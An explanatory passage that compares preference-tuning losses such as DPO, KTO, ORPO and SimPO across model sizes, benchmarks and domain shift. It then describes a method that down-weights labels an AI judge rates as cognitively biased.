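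The study could have missed small improvements. To allow for 19 comparisons, Li required a p-value below 0.0026, and given the variation between runs, KTO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to reach it. ORPO, a loss that needs no reference model, led DPO by 4.1 points and did not meet the threshold. The results make a large advantage for KTO unlikely in this setting, because a 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from about −2.5 to 3.9 points, compared with the 2024 lead of 13.5 points on the same benchmark. However, 12 of the 20 losses ended training with identical loss values under all five seeds, so the runs may have been less independent than these calculations assume.

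Another of Li's experiments compared fewer losses across four model sizes. The table gives GSM8K scores in percent.

| Parameters | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 80.2 |

KTO was slightly ahead of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and behind at 7 billion. The 1.5-billion comparison averages three runs of each loss, and KTO's scores ranged from 48.9% to 53.2%. At 3 billion, KTO had one run and DPO had two, which differed by 4 points. At 7 billion, a software bug meant that the random seed had no effect on the order of the data, so each score amounts to a single run. Scores at 3 billion were low mostly because answers were in the wrong format. With more lenient scoring, the untrained 3-billion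 model got 62.9%, and DPO's lead at 7 billion shrank from 3.6 points to 2.5.

Ethayarajh and colleagues predicted that DPO would do better than KTO when labels contain little noise and few contradictions. Labels about mathematical correctness should meet those conditions, so the result at 7 billion parameters matches the prediction and the result at 1.5 billion does not. Rankings at one model size may also not hold at another. SimPO, a loss that drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length, was the only variant significantly worse than DPO at 1.5 billion, but it had the highest score at 7 billion. On MATH, a harder benchmark, KTO and DPO scored almost the same at 1.5 billion, with 26.6% and 26.5%.

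DPO's lead over KTO was clearer with human preferences. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. One task was to summarize Reddit posts, and the other used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Two judge models compared each trained model's outputs with those of the fine-tuned model it started from. DPO won 62% to 69% of these comparisons and KTO won 52% to 59%. DPO was 10 to 12 points ahead for each task and judge.

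The judge was right only about 70% of the time, but these random errors shrink differences more often than they create them. A larger concern is that Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, but describe no such step for KTO. In the humanline experiments, online data alone raised DPO's win rate by about 7 points, so it could account for much of the gap. Spangher and colleagues also did not tune KTO's weights for desirable and undesirable responses.

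The order changes again when the test data differ from the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. After supervised fine-tuning on the Reddit data, the DPO model's summaries beat the human-written ones 58% of the time, and the KTO model's did so 51% of the time. They also trained OLMo-3-7B on safety preferences about cybercrime and tested it on requests involving violence. Without supervised fine-tuning, 76% of the KTO model's responses passed an automated safety check, compared with 58% for DPO. They suggest that labeling each response separately may have helped KTO. KTO treats the less safe response as undesirable in itself, whereas DPO only has to make it less likely relative to the other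 response.

Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the loss. Training on news articles with preferred summaries written by a larger model, instead of on the Reddit data, raised KTO's win rate on news from 51% to 83% and DPO's from 58% to 79%. However, the trained models' summaries were less varied because they repeated the larger model's stock phrases. A 10% sample of the new data worked about as well as all of it.

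### Lowering β for suspect labels

Another way to allow for human error is to keep the logit rule and trust some labels less than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tests this by giving each label its own rationality parameter:

β_i = σ(k · (θ − D_i))

D_i is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that label i reflects a cognitive bias. β_i is one half when D_i = θ and falls as D_i rises, and k sets how sharply it falls. Reward model training then minimizes the usual loss with the reward difference multiplied by β_i, so labels with a low β_i count for less. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a label with D_i = 0.2 has a β_i of 0.998, while one with D_i = 0.6 has a β_i of 0.002 and almost no influence.

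The experiments used two sets of questions, BRU and CogBias, that tend to lead people into known errors. In a classic example, people read about a woman with a history of activism and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29. The researchers simulated the labels, normally creating three pairs for each question in which the biased answer was preferred and one in which the correct answer was.

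They trained a reward model on these pairs and then used it to train Mistral-7B with GRPO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CogBias. Before training, Mistral-7B scored 42.4%.

| Biased labels for each correct label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

With three biased labels for each correct one, other fixed values and random values of β did about as badly as β = 1. On BRU, the score was 49.2% with the judge and about 10% without it. BRU had only 21 questions, so the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant. Training on CogBias did not significantly change the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

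This improvement comes from the judge's scores, since the comparisons alone could not have produced it. The biased answer wins three out of four comparisons, so under any fixed β the fitted reward ranks it first. If the judge assigns a D of 0.6 to the biased labels and 0.2 to the correct one, the best-fitting reward puts the correct answer 5.6 points ahead. If the judge swapped the two scores, the same labels would put the biased answer 7.8 points ahead, and if it gave both the same score, the biased answer would again rank first.

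In one version tested on BRU, the judge's score depended only on how much a question invites bias, not on which answer the label favoured. Accuracy fell to 9.4%, slightly below the 9.9% for β = 1. On CogBias, the judge was more than 85% accurate for 21 of the 29 biases, and accuracy on each of these rose by more than 80 points compared with β = 1. For the four biases where the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 point.

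The method also used known correct answers in two places. The CogBias judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, sometimes judged consistently in the wrong direction, and the researchers corrected this with 20 labelled examples for each bias. They also chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct answers from biased ones in a validation set. These examples serve the same purpose as the calibration questions that experimenters use to estimate an ordinary β.

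With k at 30, the formula comes close to deleting every label that the judge rates as biased. The study compared the formula with fixed and random values of β but not with deletion, so the gain may not depend on the logit rule's account of noisy choice. All the questions also had a correct answer, which the researchers could use to check the judge. But if a labeller prefers one poem to another and the judge attributes that preference to bias, the formula replaces the labeller's taste with the judge's, and no number of further comparisons would show whether that was right.
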